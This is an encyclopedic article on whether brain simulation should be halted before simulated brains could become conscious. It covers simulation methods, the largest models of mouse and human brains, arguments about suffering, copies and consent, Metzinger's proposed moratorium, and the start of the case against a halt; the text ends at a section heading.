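# Halting or restricting brain simulation before simulated minds become conscious

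## Brain simulation, its levels of detail and how far it has got

A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces some of the activity of all or part of a brain. Neuroscientists build these models to study perception, memory and disease under conditions that would be impossible in a living animal. Over roughly a century, the models have grown from a single equation for one neuron to networks with as many units as a human brain has neurons. Some philosophers and scientists argue that this work should be stopped or restricted before a simulation could have experiences. There appears to be no agreed limit of this kind anywhere.

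A system is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. A creature that experienced colours but never felt anything good or bad would be conscious without being sentient. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so someone can wrong it, not merely damage it. Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone proportionate measures against a serious harm. Governments adopted a version of this principle for environmental damage in the 1992 Rio Declaration, and people who want limits on brain simulation borrow it from there.

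### How a simulation is built

Researchers usually start by recording the activity of neurons in a living animal, either with electrodes or by calcium imaging, in which engineered proteins light up when a neuron is active. Then they kill the animal, fix its brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses (the contacts through which one neuron acts on another). Modellers then choose equations for the neurons, adjust the unknown quantities until the simulated network's activity resembles the recordings, and run the simulation. Some also attach a simulated body, so that the network's output moves muscles and the movement changes the network's sensory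 input. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the full sequence, but few projects complete it, and the largest simulations so far have had no connectome to work from.

The choice of neuron model decides how much of the biology gets in. The simplest spiking model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which reduces the cell to one number, the voltage *u* across its membrane. Incoming current pushes *u* up and a leak pulls it back towards a resting value. When *u* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse, and *u* drops to a reset value. The computer moves time forward in small steps and at each step works out

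new *u* = *u* + (Δt / τ) × [(*u*_rest − *u*) + R × I]

where Δt is the length of the step, τ measures how slowly the membrane responds, R is its resistance and I is the incoming current.

Suppose the resting and reset voltages are both −65 millivolts, the threshold is −50, τ is 20 milliseconds, the step is 1 millisecond, and the current is strong enough that R × I equals 20 millivolts. If the voltage is now −55, the leak contributes −10 and the current +20. Their sum is 10, and a twentieth of that is 0.5, so the new voltage is −54.5. This is below the threshold, so the neuron doesn't fire. Some steps later the voltage reaches, say, −50.2, and the same calculation gives −49.94. The neuron fires and its voltage resets to −65. Under this steady current, the voltage takes 28 steps to climb from rest to threshold, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second.

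The model includes nothing else inside the neuron. Modellers call this kind of neuron a point neuron because it has no branches or shape. To simulate a network, the computer repeats the sum for every neuron, with the current now coming from other neurons' spikes. It weights each spike by the strength of the connection and by whether the connection excites or inhibits.

More detailed neuron models require more arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues put the integrate-and-fire neuron at 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the sodium and potassium channels that produce a real neuron's spikes, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron's branches into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, so that a signal can build up in one branch and fade in another. Simulating the atoms of a single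 channel for a few microseconds already strains the best hardware, and nobody expects to simulate even one whole neuron that way soon. With integrate-and-fire neurons, a network the size of a fly's brain can run on a single graphics processor, since its neurons need at most about 6 billion operations a second, leaving the synapses aside.

Simulations also model synapses at different levels of detail. The simplest give each synapse a fixed strength. Better ones let the strength rise or fall over a few seconds of use, and the most ambitious include long-term plasticity, the lasting changes that brains are thought to rely on for learning. Many large simulations omit long-term plasticity, and a neuron count alone doesn't show whether it is included.

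### Simulation and emulation

In ordinary usage "simulation" covers all of this, but Zanichelli and colleagues use the word more strictly, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

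A whole-brain emulation is a simulation meant to match a whole brain's components and internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. No one knows which level is enough. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the longer report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) set a minimum of nearly all the neurons, an accurate synapse-level connectome, a diversity of cell types, point neurons or more detailed neuron models, and time steps fine enough to follow spikes. They stress that a model can meet this minimum and still be a poor likeness of the brain. The report and the website also define "whole" differently. The report requires at least 90% of an animal's neurons, while the website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, so anyone who writes "whole-brain emulation" into a rule will have to choose a threshold.

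### Two meanings of "region-level model"

Proposals to stop at an intermediate stage tend to use the idea of a brain region, but "region-level model" can mean two quite different things.

A single-region model simulates one part of a brain, such as a piece of cortex, neuron by neuron. The best-known example is the model of part of a rat's cortex built by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. It has 4.2 million neurons, complete with branches and ion channels, and 14.2 billion synapses.

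The other is a coupled-region model. It covers a whole brain, but each region is a single unit described by a few equations. A typical equation looks like

τ × (rate of change of r_i) = −r_i + F(sum over j of w_ij × r_j + input_i)

where r_i is the average activity of region i, w_ij is the strength of the connection from region j to region i, and F is a curve that keeps activity from growing without bound. There are no neurons in it at all. The Virtual Brain, a software platform that clinical researchers use to model epilepsy, works in this way, taking the connection strengths from a patient's brain scans. The simZFish model of a larval zebrafish, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, uses the same device for smaller groups of cells: one node stands for a population and carries one number, its average firing rate.

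A model of a whole human brain can be much smaller than a model of a small piece of rat brain. A coupled-region model of a human brain with 80 regions and two equations for each has 160 variables. The Blue Brain model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat brain has many millions, and it includes about thirty times as many neurons as an entire fly has.

If a funder allowed simulation "up to the region level", the rule could be read in two ways. If it refers to coupled-region models, it permits a crude model of a whole human brain but rules out neuron-by-neuron models of anything. If it refers to single-region models, it permits simulating millions of detailed human cortical neurons and perhaps forbids connecting them to the rest of a brain. Unless the funder specifies which it means, two laboratories could each believe that they were complying and the other was not.

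### From the worm to the human brain

Most of the relevant research is on five animals. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except those for the mouse-cortex simulation, which come from the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (November 2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recordings of single neurons | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
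| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Whole nervous system; about ten datasets | About half the neurons at once | 136 detailed neurons with a body; zigzag crawling |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged at synaptic resolution; corrections unfinished | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Mostly single circuits, such as 3,000 neurons for eye movement |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Most of the brain's volume, but not every cell separately | About 127,000 point neurons with wiring from a connectome |
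| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million cortical neurons, twice a second | Whole cortex, 9 to 10 million multi-compartment neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Up to about 100 neurons from one probe during surgery | 86 billion point neurons with wiring estimated from brain scans |

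Progress is uneven across the columns. In the human row, the simulation has as many neurons as the real brain, but the map covers less than a millionth of the brain. In the worm row, the map has existed since 1986, but the simulation still covers fewer than half of the cells. No one has individually recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time, even in the worm.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

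The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne in 2005, and it ran until 2024. The team had no connectome of rat cortex to copy, so it placed virtual neurons of 60 shapes at the densities that anatomists had measured, let their branches grow, and put synapses where the branches of two cells came close together. It then pruned the synapses until their density matched that of real tissue. It fitted the ion channels to recordings from brain slices. The finished model's spontaneous activity and its response to a simulated touch on the whiskers were comparable to those of a living rat.

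It is debatable how much that agreement proves. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that some of the tests drew on parts of the cortex other than the one the team had modelled. They also cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's objection that such wiring is realistic only statistically, since it is one of very many possible connectomes and no rat ever had it. Because quite different parameter settings can produce similar activity, a good match does not show that the underlying mechanism is right. Blue Brain aimed at emulation in the strict sense defined above, but could not show that it had achieved it.

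Markram took the ambition to the European Union, which chose the Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes in 2013, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. The project drew attention by promising a computer simulation of the entire human brain within that decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow focus, and after a reorganisation the simulation was no longer the central goal. By its end in 2023 the project had not simulated a human brain, but it had produced EBRAINS, a shared platform of brain data and modelling tools, along with a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers with brain-like circuitry, models of connected brain regions for planning epilepsy surgery, and ethics research. Regulators can take some comfort from that record, though it covers only one programme using tools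 from 2013.

### Data as the bottleneck, and what more would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues regard the shortage of data as a more fundamental limit on brain simulation than computing power, and the case of the worm supports their view. Computing power also limits simulations of mammal brains. Their website estimates that a human-scale simulation needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 billion billion operations a second. These estimates are uncertain. For the mouse, the website gives 5 to 10 million billion operations a second, at least fifty times the long report's figure of about a hundred thousand billion.

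A simulation of the 300 neurons of the roundworm C. elegans would run on any laptop, and the worm's wiring diagram is nearly four decades old. Yet when researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because the neurons also influence one another through neuropeptides, chemicals released outside synapses. No worm simulation includes neuropeptides. Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for roughly 20 seconds at most. To predict 180 time steps, about two minutes, they would need recordings from on the order of 8,400 worms.

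Researchers can map dead tissue as slowly as they like, so bigger connectomes are a matter of money and time. Neural activity, however, has to be recorded in a living brain, and optical recording is limited because light does not travel far into brain tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all of a mouse's neurons at once, and they expect that this will never be possible in humans. Mammalian emulation would therefore depend on working out what a neuron does from what it looks like, which nobody can yet do reliably for a whole circuit.

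Mapping keeps getting cheaper. By one estimate, reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. Mouse neurons are harder to reconstruct because tracing software makes errors on their long, fine branches. Correcting the tracing of a single difficult neuron takes around 40 hours of human work and costs about $400, and at current prices the corrections for a whole mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion. A preprint on an automated system named PATHFINDER claims an 84-fold increase in the speed of correction, which would greatly reduce that cost if it held up on other tissue. For a human brain, the amount of equipment needed is still an obstacle, since imaging one within ten years would take some 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

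These figures come from people with a stake in the field. One author, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon Systems, a brain-emulation company, as the report's website discloses. In the preface, the authors say they hope to attract talent to a community they put at fewer than 500 people worldwide. Their stake might tempt them to overstate progress, but they mostly conclude that there is far to go, so the conclusion deserves some trust. It also supports the case for funding more data collection. The long report deliberately leaves out consciousness. Its thresholds measure likeness to a brain, so they offer no reassurance to someone who believes that a rough likeness could already feel something.

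### The largest simulations to date

The most detailed large simulation so far is of the mouse cortex. Teams led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications (UEC) ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku and presented it at the supercomputing conference SC25 in November 2025 (Brain/MINDS, *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation Composed of 9 Million Biophysical Neurons*, 2025). The Brain/MINDS title gives the count as nine million neurons, while the university's announcement (UEC, 2025) gives almost ten million, with 26 billion synapses and 86 interconnected regions. Each neuron is modelled as a tree of many compartments with their own voltages and ion flows. A personal blog, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), reports that one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, but this figure needs a better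 source.

The simulation leaves out most of the mouse's neurons. It has no cerebellum, which holds about 52 million of the 70 million, no brainstem, and none of the deep structures through which the senses reach the cortex. The wiring comes from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and long-range connections, because no synapse-level map of the whole cortex exists. By simple division, the simulation has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 4,400 in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that microscopists have mapped. The Allen Institute shows the cortex in a resting state, not performing a task. The simulation is not "region-level" in either sense, because it models individual neurons and couples dozens of regions together. Arkhipov describes the whole mouse brain as the next step and human models as an eventual goal.

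Human-scale simulations leave out that detail. In work published in 2021, a Japanese team simulated a cerebellum of 68 billion neurons on the K computer, running 578 times slower than real time. Its neurons were points, and its connections followed bell-shaped probability curves. The largest simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is the Digital Twin Brain, by Lu and colleagues in China. It had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. After tuning, its simulated scanner signal correlated at 0.75 with real brain-scan data across the cortex. This result is less impressive than it sounds because a scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

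The Digital Twin Brain also models neurons as points, with receptors for only two of the brain's chemical messengers, glutamate and GABA, leaving out others such as dopamine and serotonin. It has less than a third as many synapses as anatomists estimate for the human neocortex alone. Its wiring comes from scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding about two million neurons on average, and within those cubes the model connects neurons at random.

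## The case for stopping before a simulation could be conscious

People who want a halt argue that a sufficiently faithful simulation of a brain might be conscious, and that if it were, some of its experiences might be bad. A laboratory could copy the simulation, speed it up and reset it as often as it liked. The simulation could not consent to any of this, and the people running it might not notice that anything was wrong. They conclude that researchers should stop before they create a conscious simulation, because afterwards it would be too late to avoid the harm.

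The precautionary argument requires only that each of these steps be a serious possibility and that the harm be bad enough for a modest chance of it to matter. But any doubt about the first step also applies to the rest, because if simulations can't be conscious, they can't suffer, and copying them harms no one.

### Why a simulation might be conscious

The first step relies on computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the hardware. On this view, a machine that performs the same computations as a conscious brain is also conscious.

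The philosopher David Chalmers gave a well-known argument for thinking so. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces someone's neurons one at a time with chips that give exactly the outputs the neurons would have given. The remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person's behaviour stays the same, including everything they say about what they see and feel. If their experience faded during the operation, they would go on sincerely describing bright colours while seeing hardly any, with nothing wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he thinks experience would survive the replacement. By the end, the person's brain is in effect a computer simulating a brain. Critics doubt that a chip could ever match a living neuron so exactly.

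Some of the people who want to build emulations already accept that a simulated brain could be conscious. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect that a detailed enough simulation of an individual human brain would have sensations and a sense of identity, and might have a claim to human rights. They assume that emulation is feasible and set aside the disputes about consciousness, so their paper is poor evidence that a simulation could be conscious. Their expectation still matters ethically, because a laboratory that hopes to produce a person can't also claim that its simulation obviously feels nothing.

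The physicist Adrian Kent is more guarded in *Replication Ethics* (2019), pointing out that nobody knows whether a description in terms of neurons and synapses is enough to explain how a human brain works. Even an emulation that matched all of a person's behaviour would have to be conscious only if functionalism is true, since consciousness might also depend on what a system is made of. These are good reasons to doubt that a simulation would be conscious, but not to be confident that it wouldn't be.

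According to Medical Xpress (2014), Kathinka Evers, who led the Human Brain Project's work on ethics, believes that a brain is always the result of its owner's experiences, and that a simulation that neglected this would be severely limited. Blue Brain's cortex was assembled from anatomical averages and has no past experiences. That may well limit what scientists can learn from it, but it seems a weaker reason to think that such a model couldn't feel anything, since newborn babies have had very few experiences and few people now doubt that they feel pain.

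### Why it might suffer

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, an emeritus professor at the University of Mainz, has developed this step furthest. According to *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), he begins from a "principle of pathocentrism", which ties moral concern to all sentient beings and only to them. He therefore needs an account of when a system can suffer. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, gives four conditions:

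- The system is conscious. As a placeholder for a finished theory, Metzinger suggests that a conscious system keeps integrating whatever it currently represents with a model of the whole space in which its representations appear.
- It has a phenomenal self-model, meaning a conscious representation of itself. Without one there might be experience, but no one to whom the pain belonged.
- Some of its states have negative valence (they feel bad), and it takes them into its self-model. A thwarted preference could have this effect, including a preference for continuing to exist.
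- Those states are transparent, in the sense that the system can't experience them as representations that it has itself produced. Someone in severe pain can entertain the thought that the self is an illusion, but this puts no distance between them and the pain.

Metzinger holds that all four conditions are necessary for suffering, so engineers who could reliably block any one of them would prevent it. Earlier, in *Suffering* (2016), he set out a first working concept of suffering and derived six logical possibilities for minimising it.

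Someone designing an artificial system from scratch could treat the conditions as a list of things to leave out, but the list is less useful to someone copying a brain. A faithful copy has whatever self-model and pain circuits the original had. Removing them would make the copy less faithful and, for research on pain or depression, useless. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* also raises doubts about whether a system could perform pain's role in regulating behaviour without any suffering. Partial models are less of a concern than whole brains, since a piece of cortex may well have no self-model, but nobody knows how much of a brain is needed for one.

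There is also reason to expect early attempts to go badly. In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. The machines would have many faults and feel their effects, and no one on any ethics committee would represent them. According to Gizmodo's report of a talk by the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg, Metzinger judged that creating such software would be horrendously unethical.

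The comparison fits brain simulation closely. Most versions that modellers run while tuning a network are malfunctioning brains, and some may be in states that never occur in a healthy animal. If the finished model could feel, the failed versions might have felt something too. An ethics review of only the finished model would not cover them.

### Copies, speed and resets

A laboratory usually needs another rat to repeat an experiment on a rat, but it could repeat an experiment on a simulated rat using the same file. Kent expects that scanning a brain would take far more resources than copying the resulting software, and that researchers would need to make an emulation run more efficiently only once. So if emulation ever works, running one brain a thousand times will take fewer resources than running a thousand different brains.

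Researchers would also have a scientific reason to restore a saved state and run the same trial again. The subject would have no memory of the previous run, so they could change only the dose or the stimulus. Nobody can do that with an animal, and it is one of the main attractions of the method. But if the subject could suffer, researchers could keep repeating the procedure on it past the point where a laboratory animal would have got used to it, worn out or died.

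A simulation running 100 times faster than real time would get through 1,000 hours of experience in ten hours, perhaps overnight with nobody watching. Today's largest simulations are far too slow for that. China's Digital Twin Brain runs roughly 100 times slower than real time, a pace at which 1,000 hours of experience would take more than 11 years. Running 10,000 copies of it would require 140 million graphics processors. But a point-neuron network the size of a fly's brain needs only one, so a large company could run 10,000 copies. Mass copying is therefore likely to be practical first for the animals whose sentience people doubt most.

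### Whether copies add up

Kent gives reasons to hesitate over the seemingly obvious claim that hurting 10,000 copies is 10,000 times as bad as hurting one. He imagines a group of 21-year-olds who are dying of a disease that has spared their brains. Scientists have just enough time to scan them, and can then continue their lives as emulations. Kent assumes for the sake of argument that the emulations are conscious, keep the identity of the original person, and have good lives. They are cut off from the outside world, and any random events come from the same prepared list each time, so two runs of the same person are identical, including their thoughts. Kent asks whether it is better to run one person, Alice, N times or to run N different people once each.

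If every life has the value V, N runs of Alice and N different lives are both worth N × V, and running Alice repeatedly takes fewer resources. Many people will feel that this is wrong, and Kent distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of that feeling. "Replication inferiority" is the view that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives. "Replication futility" is the view that they are worth no more than one run. He finds it hard to escape the thought that creating a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than creating one with a billion different people. It seems to him to make no difference whether the runs happen side by side or one after another.

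One of his arguments for futility is a problem for people who want a halt. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it's unclear why the number of machines doing the same processing should matter, or even how to count them. Someone could divide every wire in a computer lengthwise and describe the result as several computers running in parallel, and presumably no new experiences would appear. On this view, the N runs might amount to a single set of experiences. But the idea that consciousness depends only on processing is also the main reason for thinking that simulations could be conscious. Functionalists may therefore have to choose between having a strong argument that simulations could be conscious and simply multiplying the experiences by the number of copies.

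Small differences between the copies don't remove the difficulty. If an emulation glitched once or twice in a lifetime, so that a patch of colour looked slightly different for a moment, Kent thinks that the altered life would have almost exactly the same value as the original. So N nearly identical runs should be worth almost the same as N identical ones. He writes the principle as

if d(L, L′) < ε, then |V(L) − V(L′)| < δ(ε)

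where L and L′ are two lives, d measures how different they are, V is the value of a life, and δ(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. To use this, one needs a measure of how different two lives are, and Kent doesn't claim to have one.

He is discussing good lives, and the intuition seems much weaker for bad ones. If two identical simulations were in agony and a technician could switch one of them off, it would be strange to tell her not to bother. The copies that laboratories wanted would also usually differ by more than a flicker of colour, because laboratories would run many copies to vary the conditions. So copying probably does multiply the harm, though by an unknown factor smaller than the number of copies. Kent does not call for a halt and says he has no fully satisfactory answers.

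### An illustrative calculation

Defenders of a halt often say that even a small chance of sentience matters when the numbers are large. The sum behind this is short:

expected sentient hours = chance of sentience × number of copies × subjective hours per copy

If there is a 1% chance that a model is sentient, and 10,000 copies each run for 1,000 subjective hours, the expected total is 0.01 × 10,000 × 1,000 = 100,000 sentient hours, or a little over 11 years. All three inputs are invented for illustration. The table shows how much the total changes when one assumption changes.

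| Assumption | Chance of sentience | Copies that count | Hours each | Expected sentient hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Sentience ten times likelier | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sentience a hundred times less likely | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Identical copies count as one | 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |

The 100,000 hours are an average of two very different outcomes. The copies all run the same model, so presumably either all of them are sentient or none is, which gives a 99% chance of no sentient hours and a 1% chance of 10 million. The estimate also covers all sentient hours, whether or not they involve suffering. A sentient creature may spend most of its time without distress, and an hour of a fly's life may matter much less than an hour of a person's.

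The larger problem is that the 1% is a guess. Nobody can calculate how often simulations are sentient, because there is no set of simulations already known to be sentient or not. Reasonable people could put the chance at 0.01% or at 10%, which would give results from 1,000 hours to a million, so the result is also a guess rather than a finding.

The calculation is still useful. As long as the copies count separately, halving their number halves the expected hours whatever the chance of sentience is, so a laboratory can compare two designs for the same experiment without settling whether the simulation would be sentient. A review board can also start from a limit and work out how low the chance of sentience would have to be. If it won't accept more than 1,000 expected hours from this project, it has to be confident that the chance is below 1,000 divided by 10 million, which is one in 10,000.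 Board members who don't know whether the chance is 1% or 0.1% may still realise that they can't be confident it is that low.

The sum can't justify a ban. It leaves out the research's benefits, including the replacement of any animal experiments. It also gives a large answer for any system if there are enough copies. At one chance in a billion, a trillion copies running for 1,000 hours each would yield a million expected hours, and the same reasoning could justify banning pocket calculators. So anyone who relies on expected harm needs to set a probability below which they ignore the possibility, and to defend that threshold on other grounds.

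### Consent and personhood

Researchers may not experiment on people without their consent. The McGill Daily argues that if a simulated human brain became conscious, it would likewise be wrong to experiment on it without its consent. Such experiments are the purpose of the simulation. The newspaper also reports that the brain-imaging researcher Albert Gjedde asked Henry Markram at a conference whether Markram would be allowed to turn off his simulated brain if it became conscious. Markram replied that the rights of such a simulation were a topic for the ethics part of the Human Brain Project.

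Advance consent from the person whose brain is scanned may not count as the emulation's consent, even though the emulation would remember giving it. The emulation is the one that undergoes the experiments, and Kent regards it as an open question whether it is the same person as the donor. Human subjects also have the right to withdraw. If a simulated subject tried to withdraw, an unscrupulous experimenter could restore it to an earlier state and ask again in different words until it agreed. The lack of consent is a weaker objection to experiments on simulated animals, because real animals can't consent either and most societies still permit some experiments on them.

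Daniel Lim, a philosopher at Duke Kunshan University, discusses the Human Brain Project's planned simulation platform in "Brain simulation and personhood" (2014). According to the abstract on his PhilPeople page, he worries that some of the brain models running on the platform will be persons. If they are, the project's planned experiments on them would be unethical, and so would merely terminating certain models.

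Philosophers usually define a person as a being with self-awareness and some grasp of its own past and future. Sentience requires less, so a simulated mouse could suffer without being a person. Lim's worry therefore covers fewer simulations than Metzinger's, but the wrong would be more serious, because most people think it wrong to kill a person even painlessly.

How a project should respond to the worry depends on which models could be persons. If only a model of a whole human brain could be one, researchers could avoid the problem by modeling single regions instead. But people who have lost an entire cerebral hemisphere to surgery are plainly still persons, so researchers can't safely assume that a model of less than a whole brain is not a person. A limit designed to meet Lim's worry would have to specify how much of the brain, or which parts, researchers could model.

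The case he had in mind never arose, because the project ended without producing a simulated human brain. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* puts the project's cost at about €600 million.

### Why no one might notice

According to Discover Magazine, an injured animal cries out or limps, but neural organoids (small clusters of brain cells grown in a dish) and human brains that scientists keep alive outside the body have almost no means of expressing anything.

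Many simulations are in the same position. The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku has no brainstem, muscles or voice, so if it were in pain it couldn't flinch or squeal. A coupled-region model of a human brain can't report anything either.

Unlike organoid researchers, modellers can read the value of every variable at every moment, but they have no way to tell which values indicate distress. In a living mouse, they can match patterns of activity to behaviour. A simulated cortex without a body has no behaviour to match, and it may not use the same patterns. A team could therefore have a complete record of a simulation's suffering and not recognise it.

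### Why the halt has to come first

A laboratory that promised to stop only once it had good evidence of consciousness would have to get that evidence by running the simulation. Any suffering during those runs, or in earlier drafts and parallel copies, would already have happened. If suffering is hard to notice, the evidence would arrive late or not at all.

In *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, McKeown (2023) describes a dilemma for organoid researchers. If they try to find out which organoids are conscious, they succeed only by creating organoids that suffer, but if they don't try, they may go on causing suffering without knowing it. Brain simulation raises the same problem, because finding out where consciousness begins would require running a conscious simulation. Anyone who wants to be sure of never creating one has to stop before that point, without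 knowing how far away it is.

Stopping a simulation after it becomes conscious may also be wrong in itself. If Lim is right, a laboratory that discovers its simulation is a person can't simply end the run. It also seems unacceptable to keep the simulation going indefinitely, at considerable expense, in a body and a world that nobody designed for it to live in.

One reply is that switching off a simulation isn't like killing, because the file survives and someone can start it again. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) takes a version of this view, arguing that deleting one copy of an emulated person seems at worst like damage to property if other copies exist, since someone can restore it from a backup. Deleting the last copy, it argues, should count as murder, because it deprives everyone else of a unique store of knowledge and experiences. A laboratory that accepted this could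 stop a run with a clear conscience as long as it kept the data. But the reply doesn't address suffering, because keeping a backup doesn't undo what a simulated person suffered during the run. A laboratory that never restarted the file would also need some reason for thinking that this differed from deleting it.

Commercial pressure could make a late halt even harder. Metzinger expects businesses to find artificial suffering attractive if it helps machines learn faster, just as he thinks conscious self-representation helps humans learn faster. There is little evidence for that. But even if suffering doesn't help machines learn, a company that has built its product on a simulation will have a strong incentive to doubt any evidence that the simulation is in pain.

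Artificial intelligence raises a parallel case. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers what it would involve to make Emma, an imagined AI system who merits moral consideration, safe and obedient. It concludes that this process is likely to treat such systems in deeply wrong ways, and recommends delaying their development until people have resolved the ethical issues. In both cases the useful work and the mistreatment are largely the same activity, so better conduct afterwards can help only to a limited extent. Rules of conduct such as those Sandberg (2014) proposes for virtual animals in *Ethics of brain emulations* assume that the animals will exist.

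Because nobody knows where consciousness begins, a limit set safely below that point will also rule out simulations that would never have felt anything. People who favour an early halt accept this loss because they think it is smaller than the possible harm. Most of the disagreement is about how the two compare.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In 2021, the philosopher Metzinger turned the argument into a policy proposal. He called for a global moratorium until 2050 on what he terms synthetic phenomenology, the creation of conscious experience in artificial systems. The moratorium would cover all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. No government appears to have adopted the proposal.

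Thomas Metzinger wants to prevent what he calls an explosion of negative phenomenology, a sudden and enormous increase in bad experience. He thinks biological evolution caused the first one by filling the Earth with animals that can suffer. Artificial minds could cause a second, because they might come to outnumber all the biological minds that have ever lived. It might be impossible to reverse, and some of the suffering might be of kinds that humans can't imagine. In a 2022 Sentience Institute interview, *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development*, he said that "we should always err on the side of caution".

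The phrase "knowingly risks" matters most for brain simulation, because few modellers are trying to produce consciousness. The team that simulated the mouse cortex wanted a tool for studying the brain, so the ban would apply to them only if they knew of the risk. It would seem not to apply to someone who had never thought about the question. That would give laboratories a reason not to ask, unless the rule also required them to assess the risk before they started. On a stricter reading, anyone who has heard of Metzinger's argument counts as knowing about the risk, and the ban could cover much of computational neuroscience.

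The ban's 2050 end date could change. Metzinger describes an open-ended research process that would gradually replace the blanket ban with more detailed constraints, based on better evidence. This process might lead to repeal before 2050 or to a strict ban that continues after it. It might also produce a policy that distinguishes which kinds of conscious experience, if any, people want to create in machines.

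For that to happen, researchers would need a theory of suffering that isn't tied to one kind of hardware. Metzinger wants the theory to establish which aspects of suffering depend on having a particular sort of body, and which ones engineers can block. He also proposes a unit called the negative self-model moment, a single moment in which a system experiences a bad state as real and as its own. Counting these moments would be better than counting sentient hours, which include neutral and pleasant experience. Nobody can currently count either in a machine.

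He acknowledges several obstacles. Introspection may be the only direct source of information about suffering, and it hasn't yet produced data that scientists can rely on. A theory of suffering also needs a theory of consciousness first, and people with bad intentions could misuse the findings. Still, the ban wouldn't obviously prevent the research needed to end it. Much of that research could use human volunteers, who are already conscious and can describe what they feel, so scientists could learn a good deal without building anything that the moratorium forbids.

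After serving on the European Commission's expert group on artificial intelligence, Metzinger concluded that political institutions handle speculative long-term risks badly and are too exposed to industrial lobbying, so he thinks the scientific community will have to find a workable solution by itself. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the reasoning behind his moratorium a category error. Metzinger also does not list the kinds of research that the ban would cover. A funding agency that adopted his wording would have to decide for itself whether a model of a mouse cortex with nine million neurons was permitted, and his four conditions would help only if someone could tell whether the model met them.

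## The case against a halt

Opponents of a halt can argue that a program running on an ordinary computer can't be conscious, so a halt would prevent no harm. They can also accept that there is some risk and argue that a halt would do more harm than good by delaying medical treatments, prolonging the use of laboratory animals and perhaps making advanced AI less safe. The first argument is more ambitious because, if it succeeds, there is no harm to simulated minds to weigh against the harm a halt would do.

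### What a computational functionalist has to claim

Computational functionalism is one version of functionalism, the broader view that having a mind depends on how a system's inputs, internal states and outputs affect one another. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth takes computation to be what a Turing machine does, applying a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols, step by step. Conventional computers work this way. But some functions, such as digesting food, need a particular material and can't be performed by a program alone. A functionalist could think consciousness is one of them.

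If computation is enough for consciousness, its speed doesn't matter, since only the order of the steps counts. A computational functionalist would judge whether China's Digital Twin Brain feels anything by whether it performs the right computations, not by how slowly it runs. Nobody knows which computations those are, so one can be a computational functionalist without believing that any existing simulation is conscious.

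### Is a simulated brain like simulated rain?

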